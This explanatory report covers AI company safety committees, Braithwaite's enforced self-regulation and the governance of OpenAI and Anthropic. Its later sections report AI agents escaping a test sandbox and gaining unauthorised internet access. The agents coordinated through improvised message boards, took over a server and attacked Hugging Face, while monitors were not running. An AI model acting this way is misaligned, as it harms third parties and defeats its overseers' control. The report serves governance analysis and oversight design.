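# Internal AI Safety Committees and Escalation to Regulators and Courts

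## How an internal committee with a route outside the company works

Companies that train advanced AI models publish safety promises about which dangers they will test a new model for and what they will do if a test goes badly. Somebody has to check that the company keeps these promises. A company can give this job to a safety committee, a standing body at board or staff level that looks for breaches of the safety rules and gets them fixed. Several AI companies had such committees by 2026. In some older fields, such as animal research and workplace safety, similar committees can also take a breach to an outside authority if management doesn't fix it.

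A *violation* here means a breach of a law, of a regulator's condition or of the company's own published safety commitments. A disagreement about how much risk to accept does not count. For example, if the company has run every test it promised and met its own thresholds, a committee member who still thinks the model is too dangerous to release has no violation to report. The distinction matters because a judge can establish whether a company followed a rule far more easily than whether the rule was cautious enough.

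A violation becomes an *unresolved issue* when the committee has formally raised it and management has not fixed it by the set deadline. *Escalation* means passing the issue to a body with more authority, first inside the company (for example, from a staff committee to the board) and then outside it. An *external forum* is a regulator, attorney general, court or arbitration panel that can hear the issue and impose a result. A newspaper does not qualify because it cannot impose a result. A *monitor* is an independent outsider appointed under an order or agreement to check compliance from inside the company and report on it.

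Escalation by a committee differs from whistleblowing because the committee acts as part of the company. It has a mandate, a procedure for deciding and access to the records, and if it keeps proper minutes, they will record even a decision not to go outside the company. A whistleblower is one person who decides, usually against the employer's wishes, to take a concern to someone who can act on it, with whatever documents that person happens to hold. A committee member who is outvoted and then writes to a regulator alone has become a whistleblower and needs a whistleblower's protection.

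### The chain in five steps

A hypothetical AI company has a safety framework, a published document that sets out which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level. The company promises in this framework that nobody, including employees, will use a new model until a three-week test of its hacking ability is complete. In the first week of the test, a research team with a deadline gives the model to 200 engineers as a coding assistant.

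The committee first has to find out that a model is running before its tests are finished. An analyst might notice by comparing the list of running models with the list of finished tests, or an engineer might mention it over lunch. Outsiders are unlikely to notice, because no customer has used the model.

The committee must then *decide* whether a violation has occurred. The head of research replies that the promise concerned deployment, and that testing a model on colleagues is not deployment. The argument is plausible, since *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of frontier AI rules that legislators enacted or proposed in 2025, found that the rules vary widely in whether they cover internal use. But the framework in this case includes the words "employees included", so the committee finds a violation.

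The committee *demands a fix* in writing. The team must withdraw the model, finish the test and review what the model did during the week, all within five working days. Without a deadline, management could keep saying it was about to comply and never do so.

On the fifth day, the team has cut the number of users from 200 to 50 and says it is dealing with the rest. The committee must accept that or *declare the issue unresolved*. A hesitant committee would probably stall here, because partial compliance gives it a reason to wait another week. The committee in our example votes to declare the issue unresolved because 50 users remain, and takes it to the board, which does nothing.

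In the last step, *take it outside*, the committee sends its file to an external forum. The forum can order the company to keep its promise if a law, a license condition or a contract already makes that promise binding. Otherwise, an official may agree with the committee and still have no power to act.

### Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation

The best-known early proposal for such a system deals with that difficulty by turning the company's own rules into law. *Enforced Self-Regulation*, a 1982 Michigan Law Review article by the criminologist John Braithwaite, is about corporate crime and takes its main examples from drug companies and coal mines. Under his scheme, the government would compel each company to write rules fitted to its own business. An agency would hear from citizens' groups, then approve the rules or send them back as too weak. Breaking an approved rule would be an offense.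 The company would also have to set up and pay for an independent compliance group to enforce the rules. Government inspectors would spend most of their effort checking that group's independence, its toughness, and the number of violators the company had disciplined.

If management overruled the group, the group's director would have to report the decision to the agency, and failing to report it would be a crime.

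Braithwaite's argument starts from his view that the state would never have enough inspectors. He cites the securities industry, where the National Association of Securities Dealers inspected 45 percent of its members in 1968, while the Securities and Exchange Commission inspected 5.5 percent of the dealers outside the association in 1969. The association was an industry body policing its members, which differs from a committee policing its own employer. He also visited an Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, which offers a closer comparison. Three inspectors from headquarters came twice a year, unannounced, and stayed for more than a week. The health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date in advance.

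Insiders can also do things that officials cannot. One quality manager suspected that when a sample tested at 80 percent strength, his laboratory staff would assume the test was faulty and record 100. He slipped in weak samples to see who reported them, which government inspectors had no legal authority to do. An American executive told Braithwaite that the company instructed its officers to answer only the questions government inspectors asked, whereas its own compliance staff could ask anyone anything and expect an answer.

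A company that can find violations may still be unwilling to stop them, and Braithwaite called this the fundamental weakness of voluntary self-regulation. A voluntary program will stop violations that cost the company money and many that have no financial effect. It will even stop some profitable ones, to teach employees to respect the rules. Beyond that, he expected management to ignore most recommendations. His remedy is the duty to report when management overrules the compliance director. For most offenses, accepting the director's recommendation would cost the company less than the investigation, prosecution and bad publicity that would follow a refusal.

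Braithwaite's example is Allied Chemical, which polluted the James River with the pesticide Kepone. The product earned about $600,000 a year, and the pollution eventually cost the company almost $30 million in fines, legal fees, settlements and restitution. Braithwaite had "little doubt" that a compliance group that could threaten to go to the Environmental Protection Agency would have secured a fix, in part because top management learned of the violations so late. The chief executive did not know what Kepone was until the scandal broke. Braithwaite's claim is plausible, but it is a guess, since Allied had no such group. He also saw a risk that a director with this much leverage might push management further than the rules intended.

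The scheme also sets out when the group's reports stay confidential. In 1978 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required drug-testing laboratories to set up internal quality assurance units. Industry objected that a unit would write less frankly if it knew officials would read its reports, and the agency agreed not to ask for the units' findings in routine inspections. Under Braithwaite's proposed compromise, the group's routine reports would stay confidential as long as management followed its advice. If management chose to continue a violation or ignored a recommendation to discipline the offenders, the agency would be told. Inspectors who discovered a hidden, uncorrected violation on their own could still prosecute it.

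### The weaknesses he conceded

Braithwaite devoted about a quarter of his article to objections and did not claim to have answered all of them. One objection was that agencies would have to approve thousands of separate rulebooks. He guessed that simpler rules would make up for the work, and noted that mine safety officials could by then approve most company-written plans in a couple of working days, though an unusual plan might take thirty. Local deals between a company and its regulator could also become too cozy, so he wanted national minimum standards above the private rules. Small firms could not support an independent compliance group and would still need ordinary inspection.

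He admitted that there was "no satisfactory answer" to the charge that companies would write loopholes into their own rules, except that business finds ways around every system of control. This objection is especially strong for AI, because developers write their own safety frameworks and a committee can enforce only the commitments those frameworks contain. If the invented company had left out two words, its committee would have had nothing to escalate.

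Readers of Braithwaite's drafts worried most about whether the compliance group would be independent. Management can cut the group's budget, refuse its travel requests, move it to worse offices or reshuffle its staff. Braithwaite accepted that no design removes all of these pressures, but he suggested several ways to limit them. The compliance director should answer to the chief executive or a board audit committee, never to the managers of production or marketing. In a large firm, superiors in the compliance group should decide on the hiring, firing and bonuses of compliance staff in the divisions. The company might have to notify the agency, with reasons, when it dismisses a compliance director. Each quarter the director could sign a declaration that, for every violation found, either management had corrected it or the group had reported it. Braithwaite relied most on the criminal penalty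 for directors who stayed silent. He thought a few prosecutions would persuade directors to report the company rather than risk prosecution themselves.

This last device suits a committee less well than a director. Braithwaite placed the duty on one named person, who could not claim that somebody else was supposed to send the letter. A law that places the same duty on a committee of seven must specify who is responsible for a failure to report, or the threat will be much weaker.

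### Its place in responsive regulation

Ten years later, Braithwaite revised the proposal with Ian Ayres and gave it a more modest position. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), they argued that a regulator should begin with persuasion, become tougher if a company fails to cooperate, and relent when it does. They drew this as a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, followed by a warning letter, civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension of a license and, at the tip, its permanent loss. A second pyramid ranks whole systems of regulation, with self-regulation at the bottom and enforced self-regulation next. Above that, the state writes detailed rules itself and punishes breaches, at first with discretion and at the top without any.

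Enforced self-regulation is therefore a middle option. The state can threaten it when voluntary promises fail, and can move from it to something harsher. Ayres and Braithwaite said they were not presenting it as the best idea, or even as desirable in most circumstances. They also added a weakness missing from the 1982 article. Government inspection may be more efficient than a separate group in each firm where inspectors do most good by carrying ideas from the best firms to the laggards. They also gave outsiders a role. Public interest groups would comment on the rules, sit on the internal inspection group where feasible (a union on a workplace safety group, for instance), and learn when management defied the group.

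The enforcement pyramid bears on escalation because it concerns what a regulator can do once a committee turns to it. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air will hardly ever use it, and the station knows that. Smaller penalties that an official would really impose can worry management more, and a committee that can point to them bargains from a stronger position. The evidence for the pyramid was thin in 1992. A study of 96 Australian agencies had found a cluster with enormous powers that they hardly ever used, which fits the theory, but its data could not show whether those agencies achieved more than others. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) lists the pyramid as one well-known prescription for enforcers among several, including newer ones such as risk-based regulation.

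### The attraction for AI, and the main doubt

Much of the case for insiders also applies to AI. While a model runs only on the developer's own machines, employees are the first who can see that someone has skipped a test. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* lists the information gap between companies and regulators as one of three weaknesses in the oversight of internal use. Another is that the rules set fixed criteria for compliance, while an internal system may change continuously, without the distinct releases that customers demand. An inspector who visits once a year would struggle to keep track of those changes. Governments would also need people who understand the information they receive. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that governments fund the technical capacity to protect, analyze and respond to what developers disclose. A committee that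 resolves most violations internally and reports only the rest would spare a small agency a great deal of work.

Writers on AI governance have been about as skeptical of purely voluntary schemes as Braithwaite was. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) judged that self-regulation alone would likely be insufficient for frontier models, though it might help build what formal regulation would later need. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares four scenarios for governing AI models at the point of use and rates industry self-regulation the weakest. Under self-regulation, enforcement depends on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies, and some checks cannot work because they need a trusted third party to vouch for the result. These are judgments about how such schemes should be expected to perform, not measurements of committees at work, but they support giving a committee a route outside the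 company.

The main doubt is whether the committee would ever use its outside route. Its members draw their salaries from the company, may own shares in it, and must keep working with the same executives. Braithwaite replied that he had seen tough compliance groups in the drug industry frequently win disputes with executives who wanted to put profit ahead of safety, and that a chief executive, like a politician, cannot risk antagonizing every constituency in the firm. He also noted that American coal miners who inspected their own mines before each shift regularly recorded serious violations in a book that government inspectors read.

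This is evidence of independence, though much of it comes from confidential interviews that nobody else can check. But none of the existing arrangements Braithwaite described included the decisive step of requiring an internal group to tell the government when management had overruled it, so in 1982 that part of the plan was still untested. The drug company groups won their disputes inside the firm. The miners recorded hazards routinely, and inspectors ignored any that the mine had since fixed.

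The number of escalations also doesn't show whether a committee is doing its job. A committee may never have gone outside the company because management always gives way to the threat, or because the committee has stopped making threats. An outsider can't tell which from the record alone. Braithwaite proposed that government auditors continually check whether the internal group was finding and reporting what it should, and that the government keep some direct inspection of the company. An official who found an uncorrected violation could then demand the group's file and see whether its director had failed to report it.

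## Safety committees at AI companies in 2026

Two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had board-level safety committees in late 2026. OpenAI's committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, can stop a model's release. Two attorneys general negotiated the committee's terms, but it has no stated route to an outside authority. Anthropic's committee is part of the company's own board, and an independent trust chooses most of the directors. The trust's formal powers do not extend beyond the board.

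### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI has one safety body made up of staff and another made up of directors. The staff body, the Safety Advisory Group, assesses the risks of a new model and recommends safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety framework. But the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated substitute decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

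OpenAI set up its committee of directors, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). Its four directors included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who was therefore helping to review his own company. The committee had 90 days to make recommendations to the full board and could only advise. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon machine learning professor who works on AI safety, joined while OpenAI still listed Altman as a member. In September 2024 the board set out the committee's authority in a resolution that OpenAI has not published. By 2026 the committee's members were all part-time directors, and none were executives.

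### The terms agreed with California and Delaware

The SSC's present position comes from a bargain over OpenAI's corporate structure. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the proposal. California's supervises charitable assets in the state, and Delaware's represents the people a Delaware nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. In October 2025, after about a year, both agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains one version of the list, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarizes the other, which is nearly identical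 on safety.

Under the revised plan, the business belongs to a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors.

On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most kinds of work) benefits all of humanity. A director who voted to release a dangerous model because a delay would hurt the share price would violate the company's charter.

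The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit. It oversees safety and security practices in model development and deployment, and OpenAI agreed to a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

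The SSC can stop a model if its members think the rules are too weak. This is a wider power than Braithwaite proposed for his compliance groups, which would have enforced only government-approved rules.

The committee's chair, Kolter, must sit on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives all the safety information that the company's directors receive. OpenAI also had a year to ensure that at least one more director served only on the nonprofit's board.

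The memorandum gives the committee some protection against undisclosed changes. OpenAI must promptly send California the contract behind the approval right and any material amendment to it. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. The memorandum sets no minimum period for that notice, but it requires the nonprofit to give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in its own voting rights. The attorney general has no explicit veto over changes to the committee, but he could argue that abolishing its power to halt releases would break the agreement, since OpenAI promised that the committee would keep that power.

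It is hard for outsiders to tell how far the approval right extends, because OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the 2024 resolution and has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security". Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and AI policy advocates critical of the restructuring, asked OpenAI to publish the resolution and the relevant contract language. Until it does, outsiders cannot know whether the committee must approve, for instance, running a dangerous model in an internal test. The memorandum mentions halting a "release", which may not include internal tests.

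### Reporting to the attorneys general

The California memorandum neither requires nor expressly allows the SSC to report to the attorney general, and Delaware's published summary does not list such a duty. The California memorandum also has a standard clause that makes any other understandings between the parties on the subject non-binding, so an informal promise to report would not be binding under it.

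The attorney general has other sources of information. Senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must agree on an agenda with his office beforehand and provide timely information about its operations and its progress toward the mission. These arrangements leave out the SSC. An official could ask at the meetings what the SSC had decided, but if the committee had demanded a fix and not got one, nobody at OpenAI would have to volunteer that.

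Disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to it, so it gives the committee no right to start a case there. The committee's approval right might offer an indirect route, since the nonprofit could presumably sue the company for breach of contract if it released a model that the committee had halted. But the nonprofit's board would probably have to authorize the lawsuit, and by October 2026 nine of its eleven directors also sat on the company's board. The nonprofit could instead replace the company's directors, but that would require most of its board to act against themselves.

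The attorneys general can also act against the nonprofit's directors for neglecting the mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argued that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the SSC allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. This gives the committee's members a reason to be strict, as the threat of prosecution would have done for Braithwaite's compliance director. The incentive is weaker, though, because bad judgment is harder to prove than a failure to report. An attorney general would have to find out what the SSC had decided and then show that its judgment was careless or disloyal.

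### Two requests for delay

The main public evidence that the SSC uses its powers is testimony from its chair, Kolter, in the 2026 trial of *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that Elon Musk brought over OpenAI's conduct. In the transcript, which Not For Private Gain quotes, Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information before a final review had held up releases many other times. He also said that the committee had met no pushback.

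The delays Kolter described count in the committee's favor, because they suggest it did not approve everything. But the public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. Either request for a delay might have concerned a violation or only a disagreement about how much risk to accept. The company agreed to both requests, so they are little evidence of what the committee would do if management refused.

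The committee's part in OpenAI's worst known failure of 2026 is also unclear. In July, agents running on the company's experimental models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about earlier escapes. OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation.

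A committee that checks a company against its own rules would have had a simpler case with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The version in force, from April 2025, had no safeguards for models at the "critical" level, the highest level of danger. OpenAI justified this by saying it would update the document before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI then classed its model Astra as critical for hacking without having made the update. OpenAI had announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, add safeguards and slow its training in the meantime.

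OpenAI could argue that this was not a violation because it had described a plan for the framework and had not made a binding promise. A committee could respond that the plan was the only reason for leaving the safeguards out. A judge could settle the dispute from a text and two dates. There is no public record of whether the SSC raised the issue.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with European rules and with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. It carries more legal weight than the older Preparedness Framework because OpenAI may face penalties under SB 53 for breaking it. But Not For Private Gain found that the new framework leaves out several promises in the older one, including the promise to stop further development of a model at the critical level. The new framework also applies largely to models that OpenAI deploys externally,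 while the Preparedness Framework covers internal use as well. A committee that found a breach of the Preparedness Framework could therefore have a sound case but no obvious regulator or court with the power to enforce it.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since tried to enforce OpenAI's safety promises through more general laws. On 16 November 2026 he sued both the nonprofit and the company in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the court accepts that argument, breaking a published safety promise could have legal consequences even where no AI law makes the promise binding, and a safety committee's file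 on the breach would be useful evidence.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's account of his OpenAI investigation also suggests that an outside authority may learn little without help from insiders. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reported that he opened a formal inquiry in September 2026 and served a subpoena later that month. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages. He alleges that the company admitted it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents.

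Bonta's office already had the right to quarterly meetings with senior company staff. Nothing public shows what they discussed, but he evidently did not get the information he wanted from the meetings. If the SSC had been required to report unresolved issues, he would have had another source, though only for incidents the committee knew about.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the problem. According to The Vanguard USA, he pointed to a detailed technical report, an independent report that OpenAI had commissioned, and stronger safeguards. He also said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Bonta blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it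 endangered the public* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI announced reviews by outside evaluators working inside the company in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### Staff, overlapping boards and the missing report

Many of the SSC's critics accept that its powers are substantial but doubt that it has the means to use them. Its members are part-time directors who oversee one of the world's largest AI developers. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them with this oversight, though it had hired people to run its grant programs. The nonprofit also had no chief executive.

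The memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, so the SSC's own board can demand more staff if the committee is short of them. When asked at the Musk trial whether the nonprofit had safety research staff, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was talking about research, and the nonprofit does not need its own laboratory, but the committee still needs someone to read the test results and notice what is missing from them.

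For most of the first year, Kolter was the only director on the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the for-profit's board. In July 2026, OpenAI added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer, which Not For Private Gain saw as a possible conflict of interest.

On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation named Paul Christiano as the second nonprofit-only director. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. He also joined the SSC and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He advises the federal center that evaluates frontier models as well. He recuses himself there from all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI, so his two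 roles do not give the committee a channel to the government.

Christiano's appointment met the requirement. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, called it the "bare minimum" because nine of the eleven directors still serve on both boards. The OpenAI Foundation presented the appointment as a way to strengthen governance with people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions. Both descriptions fit the facts. Christiano makes the SSC more expert and less dependent on the company, but the SSC would need the full board's backing in a serious dispute, and that board has hardly changed.

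The nonprofit's finances also complicate the committee's independence. The SSC is part of the nonprofit rather than the company's board, but the nonprofit still gains when the company does. It owned about 26 percent of the company after the restructuring, a stake then worth around $130 billion. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this reward for rapid growth could bias the committee's decisions about releasing models.

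OpenAI's first annual public report on progress toward its mission was due around late October 2026 and had not appeared when Not For Private Gain reviewed the agreement in September. The group wanted the report to cover how the SSC had used its authority, what resources it had, and how it learned of safety incidents, but the memorandum requires none of these details. The memorandum also makes OpenAI responsible for the report, so the company can decide how much to say about the committee that oversees it.

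### Anthropic's trust and board

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation, but no nonprofit controls it. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes a different restraint on the business, an independent Long-Term Benefit Trust whose special class of stock lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees have no financial interest in the company.

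Anthropic's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit of developing AI responsibly. This applies to safety decisions too, whereas OpenAI's directors must set financial interests aside when they decide about safety. If OpenAI's board weighed the danger of a model but released it early partly for the revenue, it would break its charter by letting revenue influence a safety decision. Anthropic's board could defend the same decision by arguing that it had struck the balance its legal form requires. A committee at Anthropic would therefore find it harder to show that the decision was a violation, unless the decision also broke a specific commitment. Anthropic has published such commitments since September 2023, when it released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

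The Trust acts by choosing directors and is not an operational safety committee. It cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Anthropic announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the Trust added Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees like these may be well placed to judge whether a director is honest and careful, but they would depend on others to tell them if a team had skipped a test.

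That work would more naturally fall to the board's safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the committee's two members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. It is unclear whether anyone on the board must approve a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer such decisions to the board.

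The Trust's majority may also be less secure than it appears. The board has seven members, and Stokel-Walker counts four whom the Trust can appoint and remove. But HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a secondhand account of the filing, reports that the Trust nominates the fourth director but the board's nominating committee must consent before that person can join or leave. According to the same account, the founders will probably control that committee, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on it. If the account is right, the founders could block a change in the seat that decides a split vote.

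The seven founders also hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. According to the interpretation in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Public investors therefore have little power to push Anthropic toward short-term profit. But the arrangement relies heavily on the founders, and the Trust has no outside body to turn to if it loses an argument with them.

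Attorneys general may also have less power over Anthropic in their role as supervisors of charities. Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI's original plan would have removed this kind of oversight from the business, because no nonprofit would have controlled it. If the company had then ignored its mission, only shareholders could have complained. The same reasoning would apply to Anthropic, though attorneys general could still sue it under general laws like those Bonta used against OpenAI.

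| Body | Who sits on it | Can it stop a release? | Who can overrule it? | Outside authority to which it may or must turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Advisory Group | Staff | No, it recommends | The chief executive or a designated substitute | None in the California memorandum |
| OpenAI Safety and Security Committee | Part-time directors of the nonprofit, with Kolter as chair | Yes, even if the model meets OpenAI's thresholds | No one under the published terms; the nonprofit can change its authority after notifying the attorney general | None; the attorney general receives notice of changes to its powers, but no reports from it |
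| Anthropic board, with its safety and risk committee | Seven directors, two of them on the committee | No explicit mandate that Frazier could recall | The Trust can replace directors it elects; founders control votes on the others | None in the prospectus's opening summary |
| Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake | Only indirectly, by changing the board | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | None in the prospectus's opening summary |

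The power to choose or remove executives can also fail when a board uses it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which then had full authority over the company, dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had voted against him left. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about safety. But a safety committee that halted a valuable model could face similar pressure from employees and investors. The 2023 board had no regulator or court ready to confirm its decision, and under the published terms the SSC would also have to resist that pressure alone.

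## How violations reach a committee

OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but only if it learns that something is wrong. Reports of a possible violation can come from employees, monitoring software, internal auditors or outsiders. Someone usually sees a report before the committee does and can decide that it isn't worth passing on.

### From a report to a referral

Suppose one of the 200 engineers in the earlier example, who received a model before its hacking test was finished, wonders whether she should have it. She could ask her manager, but he likes the new coding assistant and may tell her not to worry. She could also write to the committee directly. A member of its staff would log her message with a date and a number (*receipt*) so that it isn't lost by accident, and tell her within a set time that someone is looking into it (*acknowledgement*). The European Union's 2019 whistleblower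 directive gives companies seven days to acknowledge a report and generally three months to say what they have done about it.

The staff member then rates the message by severity, which is called *triage*. A missing signature on an old test record can wait for the monthly list, but an untested model that people are already using needs attention right away. Whoever does the triage has a lot of power, because a serious problem rated as minor may never reach the committee.

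An *automatic referral rule* limits a manager's power to decide which events reach the committee. It lists events that must go to the committee whatever anyone thinks of them, such as any use of a model before its tests are complete. The manager can still argue that the early use was harmless, but must make that argument to the committee.

The rule should cover events that might turn out not to be violations. The engineer doesn't know whether the safety framework covers internal use, and she shouldn't have to find out before she reports what she saw.

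### Seven weeks of signals at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of warnings that failed to reach the right people at an AI company. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that gives the dates of the main signals and decisions. OpenAI's agents (AI models working on tasks by themselves) found ways around restrictions meant to keep them working separately and, in many cases, without internet access.

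| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note on a shared server asking other agents for a missing file | Nobody, as far as is known | Nothing |
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team | Not public |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a hacking test and an improvised message board | On-call staff | Advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
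| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity crashed the server, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | Incident responders and their leaders | Took the server offline, repaired it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents regained internet access, set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | Nobody, as far as is known | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | Staff who read the announcement | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was safe |
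| 19–20 July | Another alert led to stolen credentials that matched Hugging Face's records | Security staff | Began stopping the tests and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were the attackers until a week after the break-in ended, when the victim had already gone public. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, reported that the company knew in late May that its models were reaching the open internet. More precisely, a team inside the company knew. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical report, the leaders who handled the July crash were unaware of the message board and did not understand why messages between agents mattered. Yet the on-call staff had connected the suspicious activity to a message board a week before the crash.

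The June decision is easier to defend than it looks, because a hacking test is bound to produce activity that resembles hacking, and the on-call staff had to judge whether this activity was bad enough to interrupt the work. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes their decision as one about whether to stop the evaluation. But they could have let the test run and still told someone more senior what they had found. A company should set a much lower bar for referring a concern than for stopping a test, since a referral takes only an email and stopping a test delays the work.

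The responders in July treated the crash as a server break-in. They repaired the server, closed the route they had found, and reported the software flaw to its maker, which was sensible security work. But if they had known about the earlier sightings, they might have asked why the agents kept trying to get out, and whether it was wise to restart the tests two days after the alert. OpenAI later acknowledged that this kind of behavior does not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response."

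Familiarity may have made the signals seem less urgent. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while." Staff who see the same odd behavior every few weeks may stop reporting it, although repetition is itself a reason to tell a committee.

### When the Safety and Security Committee found out

The public record doesn't show when anyone first told OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The committee was involved by 24 July, four days after OpenAI had linked its agents to the attack. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement from that day, which said that the company's review had "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee."

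What needs fixing depends on when the SSC found out. If it heard nothing until late July, reports were not reaching it in time, and a more independent or expert committee would have done no better. Kolter's right to see the directors' safety information would not have helped him if the directors had not heard either. If the SSC knew in May or June and let the tests continue, it misjudged the information it had.

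### Warnings from staff and outsiders

In *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, a New York Times story that DT Next reprinted under the same title, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed.

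The account relies on unnamed employees and on messages the Times saw, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them. But the warning was about a real gap. OpenAI has software that checks the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, and Not For Private Gain quotes the company's admission that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident."

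The two employees had taken their concern past their managers to top executives, which would normally avoid the people most likely to suppress it. But these executives were also responsible for the release schedule. A reporting channel that ends with the chief executive or the president can't solve that problem. Every safety complaint could instead go to both the committee and management at the same time, so that executives could answer it but not close it. SB 53 requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, which makes complaining easier but does not by itself give a committee the time or staff to read the complaints.

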